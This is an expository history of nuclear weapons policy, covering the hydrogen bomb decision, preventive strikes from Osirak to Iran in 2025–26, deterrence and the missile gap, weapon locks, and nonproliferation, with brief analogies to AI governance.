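|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (United States) | Two-stage, with liquid deuterium | About 10 million |
| November 1952 | King (United States) | Fission only | 500,000 |
| 12 August 1953 | Layer Cake (Soviet Union) | Single-stage, with lithium deuteride | About 400,000 |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (United States) | Two-stage, with lithium deuteride | 15 million |
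| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet Union) | Two-stage, with lithium deuteride | About 1.6 million |

Strauss counted the August 1953 test as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which made the American lead about nine months, and he believed Truman had acted only just in time. But the bomb tested that August, the Layer Cake, was less powerful than King, an American bomb that used no fusion. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares tests of matching designs and puts the lead at three years. This is the fairer comparison for bombs of almost unlimited power, though Mike was an experimental device that no aircraft could have dropped, while the Layer Cake was already a usable bomb. Goncharov goes further and claims that by 1955 the Soviet Union had drawn level and in some ways moved ahead. He points out that the first hydrogen bomb dropped from an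 aircraft was Soviet, and he had helped to design it.

### York's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975), a physicist who had directed the second American weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it did. He also assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, so it would already have had the King fission bomb by then. The Soviet Union would therefore have caught up with the United States in the power of a single bomb but not passed it.

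The American government would have known at once that the Soviet explosion was partly thermonuclear, and would have started a crash programme with wide support. That programme would have led to a test like Mike in April 1956 if it had moved at the speed of the real one. York thought it would probably have gone faster, because by 1953 scientists would have had results from boosted bombs and much better computers. He put the likely date between September 1955 and April 1956.

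In York's "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its two-stage bomb in November 1955, and neither country would have been more than a few months ahead of the other. A country usually needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories to build them. York thought the Soviet test would more probably have slipped to 1957 or 1958, because there would have been no Mike test to show Soviet scientists that a better design existed. The United States would then have led again.

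York also thought waiting might have made an agreement possible. If neither country had found the two-stage design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, the two leaders might have agreed to go no further, because they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He considered such an agreement much less likely than not, but valuable enough to justify a small risk.

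Goncharov's later account supports York on how much the American tests helped. After Bravo, Soviet scientists were sure that an efficient design existed. They had already ruled out the classical Super and saw no future in enlarging the Layer Cake, so they concluded that the efficient design must have two stages. They worked out how to compress the fuel with radiation in March and April 1954. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks in its title how they did it "so suspiciously fast", and historians have not settled the question. Without Mike and Bravo they would have had much less reason to keep looking. But Sakharov had suggested in January 1949 that a second atomic charge could compress the Layer Cake, and one of his colleagues had been pressing for a two-stage design since 1952, so the delay might have been shorter than York expected.

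York's American dates are uncertain too. Teller and Ulam had their idea while preparing for a test that the government had added in response to the Soviet bomb. York had to assume that someone would still have had the idea if work had started later. If nobody had thought of it for two or three years, the Soviet Union could have built a real lead in very large bombs. The United States would still have had its fission bombs, so the safety of waiting depended less on York's dates than on whether those bombs were enough to deter an attack.

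### Bundy's missed test ban

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not its political conclusion. He reasoned that a president who held back would have suffered terrible political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to pull ahead, even if the country was safe. Bundy therefore thought Truman made the right choice between the two options before him, but blamed Truman and his advisers for considering only two.

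The third option, which Bundy developed from the Fermi–Rabi proposal, was an agreement not to test. Each government would promise not to set off any thermonuclear explosion large enough to send debris beyond its borders. Inspection on Soviet territory had been the main obstacle in 1946, but this treaty would not need it, because tests could be detected from outside, as American aircraft had just done. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, an interim monitoring network had been working routinely only since that spring. Scientists on both sides could have continued theoretical work, but neither side could have been sure it had a bomb without testing one.

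Nobody studied the idea, and no record shows that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further. They did not promote it themselves. Oppenheimer had warned Kennan that any proposal less strict than the American plan of 1946 would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Bundy also suspected that Oppenheimer opposed all development because he was angry at Strauss and Teller, when he could have offered them more research in exchange for a ban on tests.

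If interpreted strictly, a ban would have stopped the American tests of boosted bombs in 1951, which the committee strongly favoured. Bundy did not discuss this drawback. To avoid it, the negotiators would have needed to allow small fusion experiments, and the two sides would have had to agree on a size limit. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have signed a ban.

### Sakharov's objection

Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident and had no reason to defend Stalin, thought Teller had been right to want the hydrogen bomb. In his memoirs, quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken any American decision to hold back, even temporarily, as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and that either way they would have pressed on and tried to take advantage of it. He dismissed the Fermi–Rabi proposal for the same reason.

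Sakharov worked in the Soviet programme but did not make its decisions. In 1949 he was a junior physicist who had just made his first visit to the weapons laboratory, and he wrote these memoirs more than thirty years later. Still, his judgement fits what Stalin did in 1945 and 1946, and nothing in Goncharov's account shows a Soviet leader considering restraint.

If Sakharov was right, the majority of the committee was wrong to expect an American example to influence the Soviet Union. York could still be right, because he assumed that the Soviet Union would go ahead. His argument requires only that the United States would have noticed the Soviet tests and caught up before a lead in very large bombs became useful, or that its fission bombs would have deterred an attack in the meantime. Sakharov's point justifies Truman's decision only if Stalin or his successors would have gained a usable advantage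 from being first. Strauss believed they would have, but a country with hundreds of times more explosive power in each bomb would still have had to fear retaliation against its cities.

Bundy's proposal depends less on Stalin keeping his word than it first seems. Stalin might well have signed a ban intending to break it, since it would not have held back Soviet testing for years. The Soviet Union had no fusion device ready to test until August 1953, five months after his death, whereas a ban would have stopped the Americans in 1951. If his successors had then broken it, the United States would have been roughly in York's worst case, with King in its arsenal and a strong reason to start a crash programme. If they had hesitated, the ban might have lasted. If Stalin had refused to sign, Truman could have gone ahead after losing only a few months, with better evidence that he had to.

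The offer was therefore worth making even to a government that would probably cheat, provided the American public would have accepted the risk of coming second for a time. It also had to come before the first full test, because afterwards each side would know that the weapon worked. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush took this argument to Acheson and urged him to stop the test planned for that November. Acheson thought the programme had too much support to change, and nobody put the question to Truman.

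## Preventive attack, mutual deterrence and the missile gap

### Using a monopoly before it ends

While only the United States had atomic bombs, it could also have attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. An attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability is called preventive.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell came close to recommending a preventive attack. From 1945 he argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to force the Soviet Union into a system of international control, by threatening war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way. In November 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School that the choice was between war before the Soviet Union had bombs, war afterwards, and submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted an attack, which he denied for years. In a BBC interview in 1959 he admitted that he had favoured the threat,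 and said that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to carry it out. By then he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, but he saw no contradiction, because he had always thought that a war in which both sides had the bomb would be far worse than one in which only one side did.

John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the Nagasaki bomb, thought war with the Soviet Union was almost certain. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He did not live to confirm the quotation, and the American nuclear monopoly had already ended by 1950.

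The argument for preventive attack depends on how likely a later war is. Suppose a war now would do a country 20 units of harm, and a later war against an armed rival would do 100. If the later war is certain, attacking now avoids 80 units of harm. If the later war has a one-in-ten chance, the expected harm from waiting is 10 units, half the harm from attacking. Von Neumann treated the later war as almost certain, but it did not happen.

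The Truman administration rejected preventive war partly because it doubted that the United States could win one quickly. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Red Army could still overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a review of American strategy written in April 1950, reached a similar conclusion and added that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called that August for a war to compel cooperation for peace, Truman rebuked him. A week later Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

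### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Later governments considered destroying only a few nuclear facilities. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop it or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the American planning in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a strike would only delay China, which could rebuild at sites unknown to the Americans. He also thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.

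China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium from a site at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which they had not thought was ready. A strike aimed mainly at Baotou would have left the bomb's uranium untouched.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfuelled French-built reactor near Baghdad. Drawing on Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, without a clear order or an organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. After the attack Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to enrich uranium, with far more staff and money. Foreign intelligence services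 largely missed it, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War had stopped it.

Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it might not have had one by then even if the reactor had been left intact under supervision. Syria is a better example for them. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult anyway.

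Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined before the campaign ended twelve days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows. The US government claimed to have set Iran back by up to two years (TRT World, *After suspending cooperation with IAEA, what’s next for Iran*). But on 28 February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran again. President Trump gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as a major reason, while still insisting that the first strikes had "obliterated" its programme (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

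Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed plants. He also said that it could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). Iran had enriched this uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Grossi had told the Associated Press that the uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs (*UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

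The bombing prevented inspectors from learning more about the one plant whose condition is unknown. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026, Reuters found, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors after the first strikes. It now refuses to let them back into the bombed sites while the United States threatens further attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Some legislators have proposed leaving the Nonproliferation Treaty, under which Iran promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. One supporter wrote on X that the treaty had "neither protected our country" nor prevented repeated strikes, according to *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*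 in the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the government. He also said Iran's policy was still not to seek a bomb.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that the attempt to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to bargain away its programme has not succeeded so far. The strikes clearly reduced what Iran could enrich at its known plants, but it is still unknown whether they made a bomb less likely. Iraq's secret nuclear expansion was discovered only after ten years and a war, so seventeen months without visible repairs at Iran's bombed sites is weak evidence about what Iran may be doing elsewhere.

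### How deterrence is supposed to work

A government that decides not to attack has to live with an armed rival. Bernard Brodie, an American political scientist, explained how it might do so in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He expected no defence to stop every bomber, and even a few atomic bombs could ruin a country. The military establishment had existed to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." An aggressor would hold back if it expected retaliation in kind, so the first task was to ensure that the means of retaliation survived an attack. Brodie also saw that numbers would matter less than before. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy an enemy's economy, a country with 6,000 had little advantage over one with 2,000.

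In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research institute, disputed the common conclusion that deterrence was automatic once both sides had the bomb. He wrote that a retaliating force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the first attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. A country could own thousands of bombs and still be unable to retaliate if its forces did not survive the first attack. American bombers stood close together on a small number of airfields, where Soviet missiles might destroy them.

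The number of weapons that survive depends on how accurate the attacker's missiles are. Engineers describe accuracy by the radius C of a circle around the target inside which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys the target whenever it lands within a distance R, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the design of the first Soviet missiles, American analysts thought the missiles would have a C of about three nautical miles in real use, meaning that half would land within that distance of the target. A warhead whose blast could wreck parked bombers three miles away would therefore have a 50 per cent chance of destroying an airfield. Against a missile in a concrete silo, which only a hit within half a mile would break open, the chance fell to about 2 per cent. If the attacker reduced C to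 a quarter of a mile, the chance against the same silo rose to about 94 per cent.

If each warhead has a probability p of destroying its target silo, a country with 1,000 missiles in silos can expect to have 1,000 × (1 − p)^k left after an attack with k warheads per silo.

| Chance that a warhead destroys its silo | Missiles left after one warhead each | Missiles left after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|
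| 2% | 980 | 960 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

The table assumes that warheads succeed or fail independently, which overstates the attacker's chances. A guidance fault could make them all miss in the same direction, and the first explosion could destroy the second warhead before it arrived. No planner could test such an attack in advance. Even in the third row, ten missiles could destroy ten cities. The United States also began sending missiles to sea in submarines in 1960, and an attacker that cannot find a submarine has almost no chance of destroying it.

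### Why vulnerable weapons are dangerous to both sides

Weapons that would not survive an attack can cause a war that nobody wants. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both may want the burglar just to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

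The danger of an attack depends on how much a state gains by striking first. Suppose a state loses nothing in peace, 100 if it is struck first, and only 20 if it strikes first, because its strike destroys most of the enemy's weapons. State A does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack by B is above 20 per cent. A serious crisis might push its estimate that high, and B, making the same calculation, would have reason to fear A. Now suppose both sides put their missiles in submarines, so that a state striking first loses 95. State A would then have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before it gained by striking. Each side can more safely wait to find out whether an alarm is false, even though neither has become friendlier.

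Protecting weapons therefore calms both sides in a crisis, since the rival has less reason to fear a panicked attack. Protecting cities can make a crisis more dangerous. A defence that can shoot down 20 missiles would make little difference against 1,000. But if its owner struck first and left the enemy with ten, as in the third row of the table, it could stop them all. The enemy might therefore see even a system meant only for defence as preparation for a first strike, and respond by building more missiles or planning to fire them early.

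American officials came to accept this argument during the 1960s, but many Soviet officials did not at first. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defences saved lives and that they should limit offensive weapons instead. In May 1972 the two governments nevertheless signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site. They reduced this to one site each in 1974. The treaty kept defences small for thirty years, but it did not stop either side from putting several warheads on one missile, which helped the attacker because one missile could then threaten several silos.

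The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to defend itself against smaller states such as North Korea. In January 2025 Trump announced a much larger missile defence system, the "Golden Dome". Perry World House describes it as part of a general turn from cooperation towards deterrence, at a time when the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired.

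If a full nuclear exchange would destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union, neither could credibly threaten to start one over a smaller dispute such as West Berlin. Schelling argued that a state could instead threaten to take steps that might get out of control, a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war and Berlin is worth 5 to the Soviet Union. A Soviet leader should stay out if moving in carries more than a 5 per cent risk of war. The United States would have to accept the same risk, but it would not have to choose a war that would destroy it. As in a game of chicken, the side that values the prize more can accept more risk, so each has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. The method prevents war only if the risk stays low, and nobody could measure it. Hatz describes a proposal to adapt mutual deterrence to AI, called Mutual Assured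 AI Malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and put the Sputnik satellite into orbit that October. By December, according to a CIA history (1975), American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile programme might already be on a "crash" basis. Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The agencies could photograph only part of the country, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories were able to produce and then argued over how many the Soviet Union would choose to build.

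The intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles mattered because Wohlstetter worried that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers at their bases. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960 described three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under the fastest, Soviet planners could by mid-1961 be highly confident that a single salvo would severely damage most American bomber bases. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on a promise to close the "missile gap".

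The Air Force, which would receive most of the money for American ICBMs, expected the most Soviet ones, and the Army and Navy expected far fewer, according to notes by the CIA. The CIA itself forecast 400 for mid-1963. The agencies cut their estimate for 1961 more than once, and they issued a much lower one on 21 September 1961, after satellite photographs and other new evidence arrived. The figures appear in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961).

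| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Launchers by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, earlier forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, earlier forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Even 10 may have been too high. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND on the supposed gap, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the photographs showed four missiles at a single site, when the United States had about forty, so there was a large gap in America's favour.

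The analysts had judged Soviet production capacity correctly, but they wrongly assumed that a government seeking superiority would build as many missiles as it could. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the September estimate concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. In the meantime they built about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could hit Europe but not the United States.

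By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles in submarines. The false alarm about a missile gap, which some critics blame for this build-up, explains only part of it. The United States had started urgent work on ICBMs by 1955, before anyone spoke of a gap, and the Kennedy administration approved much of the force after it knew that the gap did not exist. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), found that the final number depended more on bargaining with Congress and the Air Force than on any calculation of what deterrence required. The alarm had created a political demand for missiles that continued after the evidence for a gap had disappeared. Still, some of the money was well spent, because missiles in silos and submarines were much harder to destroy than bombers on airfields.

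In October 1961 the United States told the Soviet Union that it knew the truth. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Khrushchev's bluff had failed, and the next year he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from where they could reach the United States. He had plenty of these missiles but too few ICBMs, and historians disagree about whether he mainly wanted to make up for that shortage or to protect Cuba.

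American analysts now made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet plans. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), they saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying even to match the United States in long-range weapons. They expected it to compensate with missile defences and fewer, well-protected missiles. But by October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers, nearly 50 per cent more than the United States, according to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault.

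It is hard to say how much of this the American build-up caused. In September 1961 the agencies had believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs in any case. But the Soviet Union had a strong reason to want more after its bluff was exposed and it withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Khrushchev's boasts had helped to create the American force he then had to match, because the Americans prepared for the missiles he claimed to have. In this case, secrecy about a weakness probably did the Soviet Union more harm than openness would have.

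### Sharing locks with a rival

Even a well-protected deterrent can fail if someone fires a weapon without permission. American politicians who toured European bases in 1960 found very few American soldiers guarding nuclear weapons, some of which were already attached to allied aircraft. Engineers responded with the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming the warhead. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe.

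His administration wanted the Soviet Union to use such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill as many Americans as a deliberate one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech. American officials shared the principle but kept the designs secret, because a detailed diagram might have helped someone defeat the lock or learn about the warhead behind it.

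In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States has shared technology for securing nuclear weapons. According to Hatz's summary, Ding argues that whether it does so depends on how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. The first locks worked much like a combination lock in the weapon's electrical circuit. A Soviet engineer who heard that the Americans had put a lock in the circuit could design his own, so a speech was enough to share the technology.

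More complex systems require tacit knowledge, which people have to work side by side to pass on. An expert cannot advise on making a warhead safe in a fire without learning something about how it is built, and his questions may reveal something about his own country's warheads. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists visited one another's laboratories and worked together for years on protecting nuclear material. The United States also supplied armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving Russian warheads. Both sides still kept their warhead designs secret.

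Chinese scientists asked for American help with warhead locks in the 1990s, and Washington refused. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that nuclear cooperation followed the political opening of the 1970s, and that China came late to the field and was eager to learn. But the two countries' weapons laboratories began working together only in the mid-1990s, and the programme ended within a few years, when members of Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The two countries later opened a joint training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation working to reduce nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear security, though experts from both sides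 still met at the centre in July 2026.

Refusing to help a rival lock its nuclear weapons leaves the rival with weapons that lack good locks. But a government that trusts its locks may give weapons to more units or keep them closer to launch, and so lose some of the safety that the locks provided. This risk is smaller for a country such as China, which for decades stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, but such a country also needs the locks less urgently.

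Ding applies his findings to proposals for "permissive action links for AI". If a competent engineer can reproduce the safeguard from a description, a state could publish it without revealing much. If the safeguard works only with detailed knowledge of the model it protects, American and Chinese developers would have to show each other parts of their systems that they now keep secret.

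## How nuclear weapons spread and what slowed them

In 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963) of 21 March, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested a single device. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

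Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast assumed that the talks would fail. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August still allowed underground tests, so it explains little of the gap between his forecast and what happened. Many countries that could have built a bomb never tried, and many others tried and failed. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) lists 17 countries that took important steps towards a bomb between 1954 and 2009. Seven succeeded, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons.

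### From secrecy to conditional sharing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had stopped the United States from sharing its nuclear knowledge with other countries, even Britain. By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested bombs and were planning power stations, so the United States gained less and less from keeping its reactors secret. On 8 December that year, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity.

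Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow exports of reactors and fuel to countries that accepted conditions on their use, including a promise not to build bombs with them. NTI notes that these deals are still called 123 agreements, after the section of the Act that governs them.

Eisenhower's agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. It never became the bank of fissile material he had described, but it took on the work of checking that countries kept their promises. Under its safeguards, the operator of a plant reports how much nuclear material it holds. Inspectors then take measurements, seal containers and install cameras, and calculate how much is missing from the accounts:

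unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material sent out − closing stock

Accounts of nuclear material never balance exactly, because measurements are imperfect. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent. Inspectors relying on the accounts alone could then miss the loss of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms for a first bomb. Inspectors can keep track of the material at an ordinary power station much more easily, because they can count the fuel assemblies.

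In its early years, Atoms for Peace often relied on promises without inspection. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use them peacefully. In May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions of sale, so that buyers could not turn to the least demanding seller.

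Miller describes how the United States tightened its terms for nuclear exports. In the 1970s it blocked planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got the sellers to add safeguards. From 1978 it exported only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including those they had built themselves, and the suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had already built the bomb, as Britain had when it won an exception fifty years earlier.

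### The Nonproliferation Treaty and American guarantees

The Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. In return, Article 4 recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing.

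In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected an arrangement similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because inspectors would have to work out what the owner of a lawful plant intended. The treaty has the same weakness. A member can build an enrichment plant openly, learn to run it and then leave at three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq stayed in the treaty and hid its programme from inspectors, who then normally visited only the sites governments had declared. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

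Countries also had less need for a bomb if a nuclear-armed ally promised to defend them. The United States gave such guarantees to West Germany, Japan, South Korea and others, and could threaten to withdraw them. Bell (2023) credits American pressure and persuasion with ending the nuclear programmes of West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. But a guarantee only worked if the protected country believed it, and France built its own bomb partly because its leaders doubted that an American president would risk an attack on New York to defend Paris.

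The Soviet Union also restrained its allies, partly by controlling their reactor fuel. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book on American policy, the political scientist Andrew Coe explains why the two rivals cooperated. If the United States had let its allies build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its allies do the same. Neither would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed their protection. Their situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma played over many rounds.

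Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years. In May 2026 they met in New York for four weeks and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Approval has to be unanimous, so negotiators kept weakening the text. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new arms treaty.

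Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the conference's failure to a deadlock over Iran, while Jiji Press points to disagreement about disarmament. The head of the Russian delegation blamed Israel and the United States in an interview with Chernenko (2026) for the newspaper *Kommersant*. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found the members still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses. Although the conference produced no final document, the treaty remains in force, and North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal. But three failures in a row make it harder to persuade countries without the bomb that the countries that have it are keeping their side of the bargain.

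### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Conditional sharing of civilian nuclear technology might have spread the bomb by training the people who could build it. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor seemed to raise the risk.

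Matthew Kroenig looked at a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance. It includes help with designing a bomb, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He estimated the "hazard", the chance that a country without the bomb would acquire it in a given year, while allowing for its wealth, industry, rivals and allies. The coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, which converts into a ratio:

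e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

Countries that had received such help were about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as similar countries that had not (an increase of 711 per cent). Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, those that had received help were about 4.4 times as likely to acquire it (an increase of 338 per cent).

These figures are much less certain than they look. Nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. Given the standard error in Kroenig's results, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28. Suppliers may also choose to help countries that were likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the effect grew larger. It also remained when he left out China, Israel and Pakistan one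 at a time. But eight of the 12 recipients he lists still have no bomb. He cites Egypt as a country that failed because it could not get enough help, yet his list includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing.

Fuhrmann's findings drew a reply from Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*. Miller later challenged the broader belief that nuclear energy leads to weapons by comparing countries with and without nuclear power programmes in each year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20 per cent for the others. When he counted only operating reactors, countries with them had the lower chance, at 0.17 per cent against 0.25 per cent. He then ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for wealth and industry or for political conditions, and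 none showed a significant effect.

Miller acknowledges that his tests had limited power to detect an effect. His percentages come from only 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction. One of the four was Iran, where construction had already stopped when the weapons programme began.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power station. Miller left out research reactors, such as the one that supplied India's plutonium. A power programme gives a country expertise, but it also attracts spies and inspectors and makes the country dependent on foreign fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A small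 research programme can provide much of the same expertise with less dependence on foreign fuel.

### Sanctions that never had to be imposed

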